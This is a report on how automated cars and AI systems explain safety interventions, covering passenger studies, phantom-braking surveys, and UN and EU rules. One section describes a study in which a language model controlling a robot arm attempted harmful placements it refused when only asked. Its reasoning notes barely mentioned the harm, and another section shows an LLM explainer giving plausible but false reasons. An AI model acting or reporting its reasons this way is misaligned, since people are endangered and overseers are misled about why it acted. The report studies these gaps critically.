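Once people no longer have to drive, interruptions become a larger part of the problem. In *When 2Talk* (2026), Hamid, Li and Liang put 41 people in the passenger seat of a virtual automated car. On some rides, the car announced every event immediately. On others, it followed preset rules to speak immediately, wait 20 seconds or stay silent, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing.

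| Average rating (1 to 7) | Always speaks immediately | Chooses when to speak |
|---|---|---|
| The communication was appropriate | 4.50 | 5.09 |
| It interrupted me | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| I trusted the decision to speak or not | 4.95 | 4.96 |
| It was useful | 4.51 | 3.71 |

Delaying a message worked well when the information stayed useful. Passengers watching a video on a phone found news of a blocked drop-off point much less disruptive, and about equally useful, when it came 20 seconds later. A driver facing a takeover doesn't have 20 seconds to wait, so this result applies mainly to passengers and to explanations after the event.

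Silence had a clearer drawback. When the car gave way to a crossing pedestrian, the selective system stayed silent for passengers who were watching the road, because they could see the reason themselves. Their ratings of usefulness fell from 4.71 to 2.39. Some were happy not to be told what they could already see, but others wanted a sign that the car had detected the pedestrian. One said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event."

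People who already trusted automated vehicles were much more favourable towards the selective system (trust had a correlation of 0.79 with how appropriate they found it). A single rule for when the car speaks may therefore suit confident passengers but worry sceptical ones. One participant said a short acknowledgement was enough, and a small pedestrian symbol on the screen might provide it without interrupting anybody. Hamid and colleagues did not test such a symbol, but it would tell passengers whether the car has noticed the pedestrian, which they can't learn from watching the road.

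## What happens when the explanation, or the intervention itself, is wrong?

Suppose an automated car brakes hard and its display reads "Braking, cyclist ahead", but the passenger looks up and sees no cyclist. Three failures could produce that message.

| Failure | What happened | Was braking right? | Does the message match what the sensors registered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False activation | The road was empty, but the sensors registered a cyclist | No | Yes |
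| Misreported intervention | The sensors identified a pedestrian, but the explanation software wrote "cyclist" | Yes | No |
| Exposed sensing error | The sensors took a pedestrian for a cyclist, and the car braked in time anyway | Yes | Yes |

A passenger who sees a pedestrian in front of the car can't tell whether a wrong explanation comes from a misreport or a sensing error. The difference matters because a misreport isn't evidence of how well the car drives, while a sensing error might cause a crash on another day.

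### Braking for nothing

Drivers call the false activation of an emergency brake "phantom braking". In a web survey of Norwegian drivers, over 70% of 3,415 respondents said they had experienced it. This is probably an overestimate for drivers in general, because fewer than one in seven of the people invited were included in the sample, and those who had been frightened by their car had more reason to answer. Respondents also decided whether the braking was false, so some may have counted a correct activation whose cause they didn't see.

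Drivers most often connected phantom braking with the shape of the road, oncoming traffic, and structures beside or across the road. Some blamed outdated maps that conflicted with the real traffic rules. An emergency brake that tests distance and closing speed doesn't use speed limits from a map, so these drivers may have been describing a different system, such as one that adjusts the car's speed to the limit. The researchers also read the manuals of eight car models from 2019 onwards. These mentioned unexpected braking and the system's limits, but used different names and descriptions for emergency braking interchangeably, which probably made it harder for drivers to look up.

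*Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (McDonald, Carney and McGehee, 2018) reports similar results from a survey of 1,212 American owners of 2016 and 2017 models with several assistance features. Most owners trusted the features and found them helpful, but many misunderstood what they could and couldn't do. Few had looked for information beyond the dealer, the manual and their own trial and error. Trial and error is a poor way to learn about automatic emergency braking, because most drivers seldom experience it.

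Phantom braking has since become a public dispute in France. In April 2025, a 2020 Peugeot 208 travelling at about 120 km/h on the A40 motorway braked fully with no visible obstacle, according to its driver, and another vehicle hit it from behind. Brussels Signal (2026) reports that hundreds of drivers of various brands then described similar events, with more than 300 detailed accounts by the middle of that year. France's vehicle surveillance service is investigating and has published a questionnaire for drivers, the Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Signalements freinages intempestifs*.

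According to J2R Auto's *Freinage "fantôme"*, investigators are examining software faults, badly calibrated sensors, and weather that disturbs the sensors' signals. Drivers can't see these causes, and the Norwegian drivers mostly named things visible through the windscreen. Both groups could be right about the same event, because a badly calibrated sensor might fail only under a certain kind of bridge. But a driver who knows only about the bridge can't tell whether the car needs repair or is working as designed.

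The French reports show that neither the cars nor the dealers have given these drivers a satisfactory explanation for phantom braking. One driver told The Connexion, in *Drivers in France bring legal case over 'phantom braking'*, that repeated visits to the dealership had not solved the problem. She now disables emergency braking every time she uses the car. The reports can't show how often phantom braking happens, since nobody knows how far other cars have driven without it.

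### How many drivers switch it off?

Most of the Norwegian respondents kept their assistance systems on despite phantom braking. A newer British survey is less encouraging. In January 2025, the consumer organisation Which? surveyed a representative sample of 1,584 car owners, and 34% of drivers said they switched off emergency braking. However, Which?'s *Is technology ruining new cars?* explains that the survey counted anybody who turned a feature off "at least some of the time", so the 34% might include drivers who did so only once, for example in a car wash.

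The Australian figure seems to be far lower than news reports suggest. CarExpert's *Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems, study shows* compares the British 34% with 16% of Australian drivers. The 16% comes from Suncorp's *New AAMI Crash Index research shows one in five drivers disabled their car's safety features*, which also gives 45% for lane-keeping features. Only one driver in five disabled anything, so 45% of all drivers can't have disabled lane keeping. Both percentages must be shares of the drivers who disabled something, which makes the 16% about 3% of all drivers.

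False activations are only one reason drivers switch features off. In the Australian survey, 23% believed they didn't need the assistance and 13% didn't trust it. The University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives* lists false alarms, constant beeping and corrections that feel excessive. An explanation might help a driver who distrusts the automatic brake because of one baffling stop, but it would do little for a driver who is sure they will never need it or is tired of the beeping.

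Many drivers still want automatic emergency braking. In AAA's *2025 Interests in Semi-Autonomous Features* (2025), 64% of US drivers said they would definitely or probably want it on their next vehicle. Drivers can want the feature and still switch it off sometimes, and a good explanation could help them do so more selectively. If the French driver knew that her car misread one type of overhead sign, she could be ready for the error at those signs and keep the protection everywhere else.

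Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham Research, which assesses vehicle risk for insurers, told Which? that reducing false interventions often conflicts with improving safety.

Suppose a fleet of cars faces 20 emergencies that would end in crashes without automatic braking. A system that brakes late prevents 18 of the crashes but also brakes 6 times when there is no obstacle, so a quarter of its 24 interventions are false. A system that brakes earlier prevents all 20 but also brakes 60 times when there is no obstacle, so three quarters of its 80 interventions are false. If the earlier system's display reads "There was an obstacle ahead" after every intervention, the message will be wrong three times out of four.

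### "There was an obstacle" and "the sensors reported an obstacle"

Sensor data triggers every safety intervention, including false ones, whether or not an obstacle is really there. When the sensors are right, a message can treat the sensor reading and the obstacle as the same thing without doing any harm. After a false activation, "the car braked because there was an obstacle" is false, but "the car braked because its sensors indicated an obstacle" is still true.

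| Message | Pedestrian ahead | Plastic bag ahead | Nothing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There was an obstacle ahead." | True | Misleading | False |
| "The car detected an obstacle ahead." | True | Misleading | Suggests there was one |
| "The sensors reported an object in the car's path." | True | True | True |

The middle message is better than the top one but not quite good enough. In ordinary English, people "detect" only what exists, so somebody who hears that a doctor detected a tumour will assume there is one. Engineers use the word for whatever the software classifies as an object, even if nothing is there, and passengers can't be expected to know that.

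A driver who saw an empty road and then reads "There was an obstacle ahead" can conclude that the car noticed something the driver missed, and trust the car more because of its mistake. Or the driver can decide that the message is worthless and ignore the next one. The wording "The sensors reported an object" lets the driver conclude, correctly, that the sensors may have been wrong.

A car can't report a false activation as it happens, because its software wouldn't brake if it had detected that the road was clear. But a few seconds later, if the car has driven over the spot where the radar placed an object and no other sensor found anything there, the display could read, "The car braked because the radar reported an object. Later readings did not confirm it." The wording is cautious because a real object, such as a fox, could have moved away in the meantime. The message would also give the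 driver something specific to show the dealer.

### When the car drives well and explains badly

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025) tested how people react when an automated car does the right thing but explains it incorrectly. The researchers showed 232 people in the United States simulated videos of 10 to 30 seconds. In some, the car stopped for a pedestrian who jumped into the road or avoided an object that fell off another vehicle. Others showed routine manoeuvres such as parking.

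Each person saw nine scenes in three versions. Only the explanation, shown on the dashboard and spoken by a synthetic voice, differed between versions. When the car stopped for a pedestrian, the accurate version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version gave the right action but the wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road." The third gave the wrong action and the wrong reason: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

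| Average rating (0 to 10, except the last row) | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rather rely on the car than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

People unsurprisingly disliked wrong explanations. Their confidence in the car's driving also fell, which surprised Kaufman and colleagues because the car drove equally well each time. Every difference between the versions was statistically significant.

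It was reasonable for the viewers to lose some confidence. Someone who hears "cyclist" while watching a pedestrian has learned that something in the car is wrong. If the explanation software takes its information from the sensors, the car may have misidentified the person and stopped correctly only because it would stop for a cyclist or a pedestrian. If a separate program made up the reason, the mistake is not evidence about the driving. The viewers had no way to find out which was the case.

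Kaufman and colleagues suggest that separate indicators for the explanation system and the driving system might reassure passengers that the car can still drive. They also warn that the indicators could mislead passengers if the two systems are connected. Such an indicator would have to depend on a real check of the sensors, or it would reassure passengers without evidence.

Mistakes about the action had a worse effect when following the description would have caused a crash. Satisfaction and confidence were then almost half a point lower, though comfort was not significantly lower. This makes sense, because a passenger who hears "Merging right" beside a lorry is briefly alarmed before noticing that the car is going straight on.

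A wrong reason alone reduced comfort and confidence less in scenes that people rated as more dangerous. Perhaps people care less about the difference between a cyclist and a pedestrian when the car has just avoided hitting one. A wrong reason reduced comfort more in scenes rated as harder to drive. However, danger and difficulty were closely correlated in these videos (0.69), so their opposite effects need confirming before designers rely on them.

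Repeated errors did not significantly change people's general trust in automated vehicles between the start and the end of the session. The only change was that people felt they understood less well why such vehicles make their decisions. The loss of trust seems to have been limited to the car in the video, at least over one session.

The experiment probably made errors unusually easy to notice. Each participant saw the same scene with a correct explanation and two wrong ones, and everything that mattered was on the screen. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why people later rated accurate explanations as more important to their decisions than the car's driving. The participants were also young, with an average age below 24, and three quarters were women.

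A wrong explanation may not lower passengers' opinion of the car if they can't see why it intervened. A passenger whose view is blocked by a lorry, for example, has no reason to doubt a false explanation such as "A cyclist is crossing." Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier research in which non-experts tended to believe a system's wrong explanations. Designers who judge explanations by comfort ratings would therefore notice only the errors that passengers catch.

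### When the truth makes passengers anxious

A faithful explanation can upset people by revealing that the car has mistaken one thing for another. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) studied this with 39 people aged 18 to 59, who wore a virtual-reality headset in a driving simulator. Each person took three automated drives of about four minutes, in varying order, and heard spoken explanations such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane."

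On one drive the explanations were vague. They used the term "road users" for pedestrians, "vehicle" for everything from bicycles to cars, and "traffic sign" for traffic lights, so a listener could not tell if the system had mistaken a van for a car. The explanations on the other two drives were specific. On one of these drives, 1 of 22 explanations contained a mistake, a rate based on published error rates for recognition software. On the other, 12 of 24 contained a mistake. For example, the car moved off at a green light but announced that the light was switched off. None of the mistakes affected the driving.

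| Average result | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Felt like taking control (1 to 7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses for feeling unsafe, anxious or confused | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

People were significantly more anxious on the drive with many visible mistakes than on the drive with vague explanations or the drive with specific explanations and one mistake. Anxiety scores on those last two drives were almost identical, so detail alone did not make people anxious. People wanted to take control significantly more on the drive with many mistakes than on the vague drive, but not significantly more than on the drive with one mistake.

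Some accounts of this research overstate the results. The preprint abstract of *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) states that vague explanations led to lower feelings of safety, but the ratings behind that statement, 4.89 and 4.93, did not differ significantly. The journal version says only that vagueness did not make passengers feel safer.

The passengers' comments fit the scores. On the drive with many mistakes, 25 of the 39 described the explanations as implausible. One wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road to check that the car was deciding correctly. Another was slightly anxious at hearing a pedestrian called a cyclist but still felt safe. On the vague drive, one said that general words made the vehicle seem to have "a better understanding of the surroundings", because the explanation was correct. That impression was false by design,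 since vague wording would sound correct however badly the car recognised what was around it.

The researchers created the mistakes by editing the explanations, not by impairing the simulated car's sensors. Passengers in this study and in Kaufman and colleagues' therefore experienced almost the same thing, a car that drives well but calls a pedestrian a cyclist. One team calls this an explanation error and the other a sensing error, but passengers couldn't tell which it was, so similar results are to be expected. Designers can't learn from these results how people would react if they could tell the two errors apart.

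The software that drafted the explanations also shows how a car could misreport its reasons without anyone intending it. It used a separate model, trained on driving data, to predict what the car would do. If the prediction matched the car's actual behaviour, the software turned the factors behind the prediction into a sentence. If not, it fell back on fixed rules. But the car may have acted for a different reason than the model predicted. If the model predicts a stop because of a red light, and the car stops because of a pedestrian, the actions match and the passenger hears that the car stopped for the light. Reading the reason from the decision trace avoids this error.

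### Is a vague explanation ever good enough?

One argument for vague explanations is that a passenger in the back seat, with no controls, can't correct a sensing error. The errors in this experiment were also harmless, so telling the passenger about each one causes anxiety and apparently prevents nothing. Omeiza and colleagues agree that remote operators and developers need the details. The car could send them this information without announcing it over the loudspeaker.

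Vague wording can also be more faithful to how the system made its decision. If the emergency brake tests only distance and closing speed, the car would have braked for a pedestrian, a cyclist or a parked van at the same distance and closing speed. "Something was in the way" then gives the whole reason, while "a cyclist was in the way" adds a detail that played no part in the decision and that the sensors might have got wrong.

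The opposing argument is that passengers may be calm because they don't know enough. Vague explanations removed the anxiety only by concealing how often the car misidentified things. They made almost no difference when the car was wrong 5% of the time (anxiety was 2.81 instead of 2.79), but reduced anxiety from 3.93 to 2.81 when it was wrong half the time. Manufacturers therefore gain more from vague explanations as the car's sensing gets worse, which is also when passengers would most want to know about its errors before booking another ride.

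Identifying other vehicles correctly can also matter more than it did in the simulator. Omeiza and colleagues point out that a motorcycle and a bicycle look alike to sensors but can move very differently, so a car that confuses them may choose the wrong response in heavier traffic. They argue that honesty, user autonomy and informed consent should guide what passengers are told. They also cite research in which placebo explanations, which contain no information, had positive effects similar to those of real explanations. If that is right, a passenger's calm is very weak evidence that an explanation was adequate.

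Vague explanations can also be hard to understand. After the vague drive, passengers called the explanations unintelligible in six comments and vague in five. One passenger wanted to hear that the light was red instead of "traffic sign". But calling a traffic light a sign is closer to being wrong than to being general, so a well-written general message might have done better.

The argument about honesty seems stronger the more the omitted detail matters to the passenger's choices. "Something was in the way" is an adequate explanation for one stop if the car would have braked for anything of that size. It becomes evasive if the designer chose it because "cyclist" would too often be wrong. Designers can check for this by asking whether they would use the same wording if the sensors were perfect. If not, the passenger should learn about the weakness in some other way, perhaps through a message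 before the ride such as "This car sometimes confuses cyclists with pedestrians. It stops for both." Nobody in this experiment heard such a message, so its effect on anxiety is unknown.

A vague explanation is harder to justify after a false activation, because the error affected the driving and the passenger felt the car brake. A soothing, general message leaves out the one fact that would help the passenger decide how much to rely on the brake next time, which is that the stop was unnecessary.

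### Can a language model explain an intervention?

Language models write fluent, friendly explanations and can answer follow-up questions, so they are an obvious choice for talking to passengers. Whether their explanations are faithful depends on what information the models receive and whether anyone checks their output.

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) describes a simulated taxi that explains why it isn't doing what the passenger asked. The passenger can ask it to drive fast, drive comfortably or stop. A neural network trained by rewards and penalties adjusts the speed once a second. One language model checks whether the car's action conflicts with the request and whether there is a clear safety reason for the conflict. If both are true, another language model writes the passenger an explanation of a sentence or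 two.

The model that writes the explanation receives the request, the action, and a summary of the surroundings, such as the car's speed and the distance to the next traffic light. It receives no information about how the neural network reached its decision. Its instructions are to explain "the most safety-relevant nearby reason" in a friendly and reassuring tone, so it gives the passenger a nearby reason that could justify the action, even when something else caused it. The justification and the cause will often be the same, because a well-trained controller usually slows down for the things that matter.

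One of the paper's own example explanations appears to be wrong. When the car sped up, the passenger read that it was accelerating "to smoothly merge with traffic ahead". The simulated road had one lane in each direction, and the controller could only change the car's speed. The car may have been catching up with the traffic, but it had no lane to merge into. Braoui and colleagues present this explanation as representative, which shows how easily a reader can miss an error in a plausible sentence.

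The design also has no way of telling the passenger that an intervention was a mistake. The first model is instructed to give an explanation only when there is a clear safety reason, so if the car slows down for no good reason, the passenger should hear nothing. If a traffic light happens to be within 50 metres, the second model could wrongly give it as the reason.

Using a better language model wouldn't solve this, because the missing information is about the controller. Fortunately, this controller has only eight inputs, so engineers could easily run the same test as for a learned filter and change the supposed cause. Suppose the car slows down with a red light 40 metres ahead and another car 10 metres ahead. These results are invented:

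| Situation given to the controller | Speed change it chooses |
|---|---|
| Red light at 40 metres, car at 10 metres | 2 metres per second slower |
| Green light at 40 metres, car at 10 metres | 2 metres per second slower |
| Red light at 40 metres, car at 45 metres | No change |

In this case, the vehicle slowed at that moment because of the car ahead, so "We're slowing for the red light" would be an unfaithful explanation, even though it sounds sensible. The language model could write its explanation after the test instead of before.

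Braoui and colleagues judged the explanations only by reading them, and call the system a proof of concept. They also tested how well a third model interpreted passengers' requests, and it got 32 of 33 right. It mistook one request to stop for a request for a more comfortable ride. The system prompts passengers to confirm its interpretation, which should catch such errors but takes time in an emergency.

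### When the language model is also the controller

*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that having one model both act and explain would solve the problem, even though the explanation would then come from the system that made the decision. In this study, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra controlled a small robot arm through software that repeatedly prompted it for the next movement. The instructions, all obviously harmful, were to put a knife in a toy basket, chocolate on a cat's platter, or vitamins in a children's snack bowl.

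The model attempted the harmful task in all 15 trials and completed it in 4. In the other 11 it ended the attempt with the command "give_up", each time citing a problem with handling the object. It never mentioned the danger to a child or a cat.

Those stated reasons were probably faithful. Grover attributes the failures to the limits of an untrained controller on a cheap arm, and the software offered "give_up" only for goals that the robot couldn't achieve. The danger is that an observer will assume a better reason. Somebody who sees a robot stop before putting a knife among toys could easily believe that it stopped to protect the children, and then trust it with knives in the future.

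The same model could give that better reason on request. When Grover showed it the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction, it declined all 15 times, naming the harm and who was at risk. It agreed to all 15 harmless versions, such as putting the knife on a cutting board. Yet the same danger did not stop the model when it was controlling the arm.

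This matters for explanations given after the event. If a user asked why the robot had stopped, the model could readily answer that a knife in a toy basket might cut a child. That reason would be sound, but it would not be why the robot stopped. Grover did not test this, but the result shows that a model's ability to state a good safety reason is no evidence that the reason affected what it did.

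The model's notes during the trials are more informative, though also incomplete. Across 464 calls, the model mentioned grasping in 95% and the harm in 0.6%. Of 44 cautious sentences, 42 concerned the robot's movements, such as lifting the gripper to avoid dragging the blade. A supervisor skimming the notes for signs of caution would have found many, but almost none about the people or animals at risk. In one trial, the model noted that it should make sure no cats were around but never checked.

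Grover warns that summaries of a model's reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, and cites earlier evidence that language models can give unfaithful explanations. Summaries were also available for only 49% of the calls. The study ran 15 trials with one model and one robot, which is enough to show that the gap between answering and acting exists, but not how common it is.

Grover proposes prompting the model, before the robot first moves, to answer whether it would carry out the instruction, and stopping the robot if the answer is no. This would be a real safety mechanism with a trigger that a user could understand. "The robot didn't start because its safety check rejected the instruction" would be a faithful explanation. The model's further comment that children might reach into the basket is less certain to be faithful, since that reason may not be what produced the "no". Engineers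 could test it, as with the taxi, by replacing the toy basket with a cutlery drawer and prompting the model again.

A safer use of a language model is to put a recorded cause into words. The software could give the model the active constraints from the decision trace and reject any sentence that names an object or reason missing from them. The taxi's explanation about merging would fail that check. If the sensors had reported a cyclist who wasn't there, a sentence could pass the check and still repeat the error, so the model would also need instructions to write "the sensors reported a cyclist".

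## What must makers tell users about safety interventions, and what do they tell them now?

New United Nations rules on automated driving require makers to tell users how the system works and whether it is on, but apparently not why it stopped on a particular occasion. The rules mostly concern people who use the vehicle, although police officers, fire crews and other drivers may also have to deal with a stopped car.

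### Two new sets of rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for systems that can do all the driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The rules come in two documents that share a technical foundation but differ in legal force. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the first, a UN Regulation, binds the places that apply it, which are likely to include the EU, Japan and South Korea. The second, a Global Technical Regulation, is a template for countries such as the United States and China, which decide whether to adopt it.

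The binding document is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the document will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News expected it to take effect sooner, in about a month.

Both documents cover cars that drive themselves in some conditions and need a human to take over in others, as well as cars that never need one. They don't cover driver assistance, so they don't apply to the cases in which French drivers' emergency brakes activated on an empty road.

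The rules rely less on fixed tests than on a "safety case", the maker's documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. This probably leaves makers a lot of freedom over what their screens display. A draft guidance document on interpreting the rules could narrow that freedom. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), an entry in an online catalogue of vehicle regulations, lists March 2027 as the possible adoption date for the guidance.

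### Before, during and after a handover

The rules require that users get clear guidance before using the system on how it works, how to operate it, its limitations and safety precautions, according to *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA. Users could learn from this guidance which conditions make the car stop, but not which one caused a particular stop.

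The January 2026 draft, as quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, requires the car to indicate at once whether a user's attempt to switch the system on succeeded or failed. This duty concerns the system's status, so a driver who presses the button in heavy rain would learn that it had not switched on, but not necessarily that rain was the reason.

The rules on handing control back to the driver may soon become more detailed. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group proposed amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The car would have to signal a handover with a light or display and with a sound or vibration, and strengthen the warning if the driver did not respond. If the driver still wasn't ready when time ran out, the car would have to stop. It would then have to tell the driver promptly that the handover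 had ended, and why.

This is the only one of these duties that would require a reason, and it covers less than it seems to. Suppose a car approaches roadworks that it can't handle and asks the driver to take over. The driver is watching a film and doesn't respond, so the car stops on the shoulder. It could display any of these messages:

| Message | What it gives | Who requires it? |
|---|---|---|
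| "Take over driving now." | Instruction | The proposals would require a signal, but not these words |
| "Automated driving has ended the handover." | Status | The proposals would |
| "The handover ended because you did not take over in time." | Reason the handover ended | The proposals would |
| "The car asked you to take over because of roadworks ahead." | Reason for the handover | None of the duties described above |

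The third message is true and might teach the driver to respond faster, but only the fourth helps the driver predict when the car will next hand back control. A maker could comply with the proposed duty by blaming the driver for every such stop without mentioning what the car couldn't do.

Another proposal would make clear that a message telling the driver to prepare for a handover does not start the handover itself. Makers could then warn drivers early, which drivers in the simulator experiments liked, without starting the time limit for responding.

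After an intervention, the user may be able to look up only an outline of what happened. GlobalAutoRegs summarises wording on the vehicle's data recorder that would let the driver see, on the car's own display, records of when the system switched on and off. These records would show that automated driving ended at 14:32, for example, but not that roadworks were the cause. The wording applies only to displays near manual driving controls, which a driverless taxi may not have.

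Fuller records exist, but a passenger has no automatic right to them. The draft that Sidley describes requires the recorder to store safety-related data in a standard format, and the maker to supply information for interpreting it. *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary of the terms in such rules, explains that national law decides who may receive the data. An investigator could therefore learn why the car stopped even if its passenger could not.

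### Could the rules require a reason?

Regulators already distinguish between several reasons for a stop. A British paper from September 2026, also in GlobalAutoRegs' catalogue, lists five when discussing what should happen after a vehicle stops itself. The table adds what each could mean for someone on board.

| Reason for the stop | What it could mean for the user |
|---|---|
| A collision | Check for injuries, and don't expect to continue soon |
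| A fault | This car may be unable to finish the trip, so another may have to come |
| Somebody disabled the system remotely | Other cars in the same fleet may have stopped too |
| The car left the conditions it can handle, such as when snow begins | The trip may resume when conditions improve |
| The driver did not take over | The driver may be able to continue by hand |

Even a message that named only one of these five reasons would be much more useful than "The vehicle has stopped", and it would still be short. The software probably already has to distinguish most of these cases to respond properly.

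Requiring more detailed explanations would be harder. Japan has asked the UN working group to consider systems in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to choosing the manoeuvre. Its paper warns that it is difficult to see how such a system reaches its decisions or to find the root cause of an accident. A law that required these systems to give a specific reason could encourage makers to generate plausible reasons that may not be true. Such a law would work better where a separate safety mechanism with a clear trigger condition stops the car.

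A badly written duty to give reasons might also produce empty messages. The Chinese robotaxi's stock phrase about "complex" traffic, for example, would arguably satisfy it. The working group's mandate requires performance-based proposals, which suggests a better approach. The rules could require that users be able to tell whether the trip will resume and what they should do, and leave the wording to the maker. An authority would then need a way to test whether users understand both.

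The group has until January 2029 to deliver its next draft proposals. It also needs to fix gaps in the UN Regulation. Another British paper found that some of its requirements have no specific provision for assessing them, and a duty to inform users has little value unless someone checks that makers fulfil it.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act sets duties for makers of "high-risk" AI systems, but these do not apply yet. Makers will have to supply instructions that cover a system's capabilities and limitations, and design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of certain individual decisions that affect them.

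Little of this applies to a passenger in a braking car. The Act leaves road vehicles and civil aircraft to their own safety laws, and requires only that future rules under those laws take its standards into account. The right to an explanation covers decisions in areas such as hiring and credit that have legal or similarly significant effects, which an emergency stop would rarely have. In the version that lawmakers passed in 2024, the duties did apply directly to some industrial machinery. But the instructions go to the organisation that uses the machine, so a technician beside a robot arm would depend on the employer to pass them on.

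The EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles matter more for cars. An amendment published on EUR-Lex extends them to more kinds of vehicle and changes several definitions to match the UN framework. If the UN rules continue not to require telling users why a vehicle stopped, the EU's may well not require it either.

### Cars that stop in the way

Stopping can protect the people in the car while endangering others. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) analysed public accounts of automated vehicles that stopped in bad places or failed to cooperate with people around them. Its table has 11 entries from local news, public hearings, San Francisco's transport agency, the police in Austin, Texas, and a court case. Four of them show how different the questions of people outside the car can be. The right-hand column is inferred from the events, since the summaries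 don't record what anybody asked.

| What happened | What people nearby might have wanted to know |
|---|---|
| San Francisco police stopped a car that was driving at night without headlights. It moved forward after the officer walked away, then stopped again. | Is it driving off or looking for a better place to stop? |
| About ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach. | Is something wrong with the whole fleet, and when will they move? |
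| Several cars in Austin stopped because of severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. | Will they stay here until the weather improves? |
| A car stopped near a fatal shooting in Austin and blocked an ambulance. | How can we move it right now? |

In the weather case, "The car stopped because of the storm" could be a faithful explanation, but it wouldn't justify stopping on a ramp. In April 2026, the engineering standards body SAE pointed out that the UN text did not require makers to report a vehicle that had stopped successfully but in an unsafe place, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). So the authorities may have to learn about some of these stops from complaints and news reports.

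Tandon and colleagues classify the incidents by the part of the system that failed: perception (recognising what is happening), planning (choosing what to do) or control (carrying it out). Control appears in seven entries, planning in six and perception in five. These counts add up to more than the number of entries because seven entries have two labels.

These labels are less reliable than they look, because a witness can see that a car blocked an ambulance but not whether its sensors missed the ambulance or its planner kept the car in place. Two entries describe cars that obstructed the response to a shooting. Tandon and colleagues attribute one to control and planning and the other to perception and planning, although the summaries contain no evidence for the difference. Determining which label is right would require the decision trace.

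### What to tell a fire crew

Police and fire crews mostly don't need the kind of explanation a passenger does. In the response to the shooting in Austin, which killed three people and put 14 in hospital, emergency workers reportedly had to steer the car out of the way by hand. An explanation of its sensor readings would not have helped the ambulance crew. Tandon and colleagues argue that in such situations "stopping is not equivalent to safety", and that cars should learn to recognise people in authority and follow their gestures and spoken instructions.

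A car that followed every such instruction would need to explain much less. Until cars do, a few facts could save time. A crew needs to know that nobody is driving, whether the car might move by itself, how to move it, and how to reach someone who can help. The reason for the stop matters when it affects one of these. For example, a car with failed steering needs a tow truck, while one that stopped for flashing lights might move as soon as a remote assistant approves a route.

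A crew that wants to override the car's decision currently has to go through remote assistance or another manual procedure. Tandon and colleagues report complaints in regulatory proceedings that this causes delay and adds to the crew's work. Reading a message on the outside of the car would be faster than making a phone call, but the message would have to be understandable from several metres away, at night, to somebody who has never seen that model before.

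The UN rules treat police and bystanders differently from users. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, "user" in these rules means occupants, drivers, passengers and people who must be ready to take over. A firefighter standing in front of the car is none of these, so a duty to inform users does not cover the firefighter.

Regulators have paid more attention to what officers can tell the car than to what the car can tell officers. A British proposal for the guidance document, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would require strategies for detecting and responding to instructions such as "pull over" or "move out of the way". Makers could meet this requirement through remote intervention or by letting the officer drive the car. The summary mentions no message from the car to the officer. But if a car stays where it is after an officer tells it to move, the officer needs to know whether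 it failed to recognise the instruction or can't carry it out.

Some proposals would at least show people outside a car whether it is driving itself. Japan has proposed a lamp on the front and rear of the vehicle that stays lit while it drives itself. In surveys in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany, about 70% of people supported making automated driving visible from outside. In comments on the UN draft, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators also suggests considering a standard worldwide signal that the system is on and operating within its approved conditions (AAMVA, 2026). With such a lamp, a police officer would know not to signal to a human driver, but wouldn't know whether the car was about to move.

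Pedestrians and other drivers have the least access to information. A driver behind a stopped robotaxi has to decide whether to wait or go round it, and would benefit from knowing how long it will be there, which the car may not be able to predict. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that regulations require a vehicle to stop when it can no longer drive, but lack details on how to get it out of that position. Depending on a check of its condition, the vehicle might return to traffic or "limp" to another place. They think outside help will be indispensable at least while such vehicles are being introduced. Makers need to plan how a stop will end before they can tell anyone how long it will last.

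Updated US guidance may eventually fill some of these gaps, though makers would still not have to follow it. In July 2026, the country's road safety regulator began collecting comments on the update, which may include chapters on emergency responders, remote assistance and the displays people use. The comment period runs until July 2027.

### What public reports leave out

Tandon and colleagues' collection is good evidence that these problems happen, but not of how often, because people report robotaxis that block ambulances and not those that pull over to let them pass. Without the number of stops or miles driven, the 11 entries can't show whether automated vehicles obstruct emergency services more often than human drivers do.

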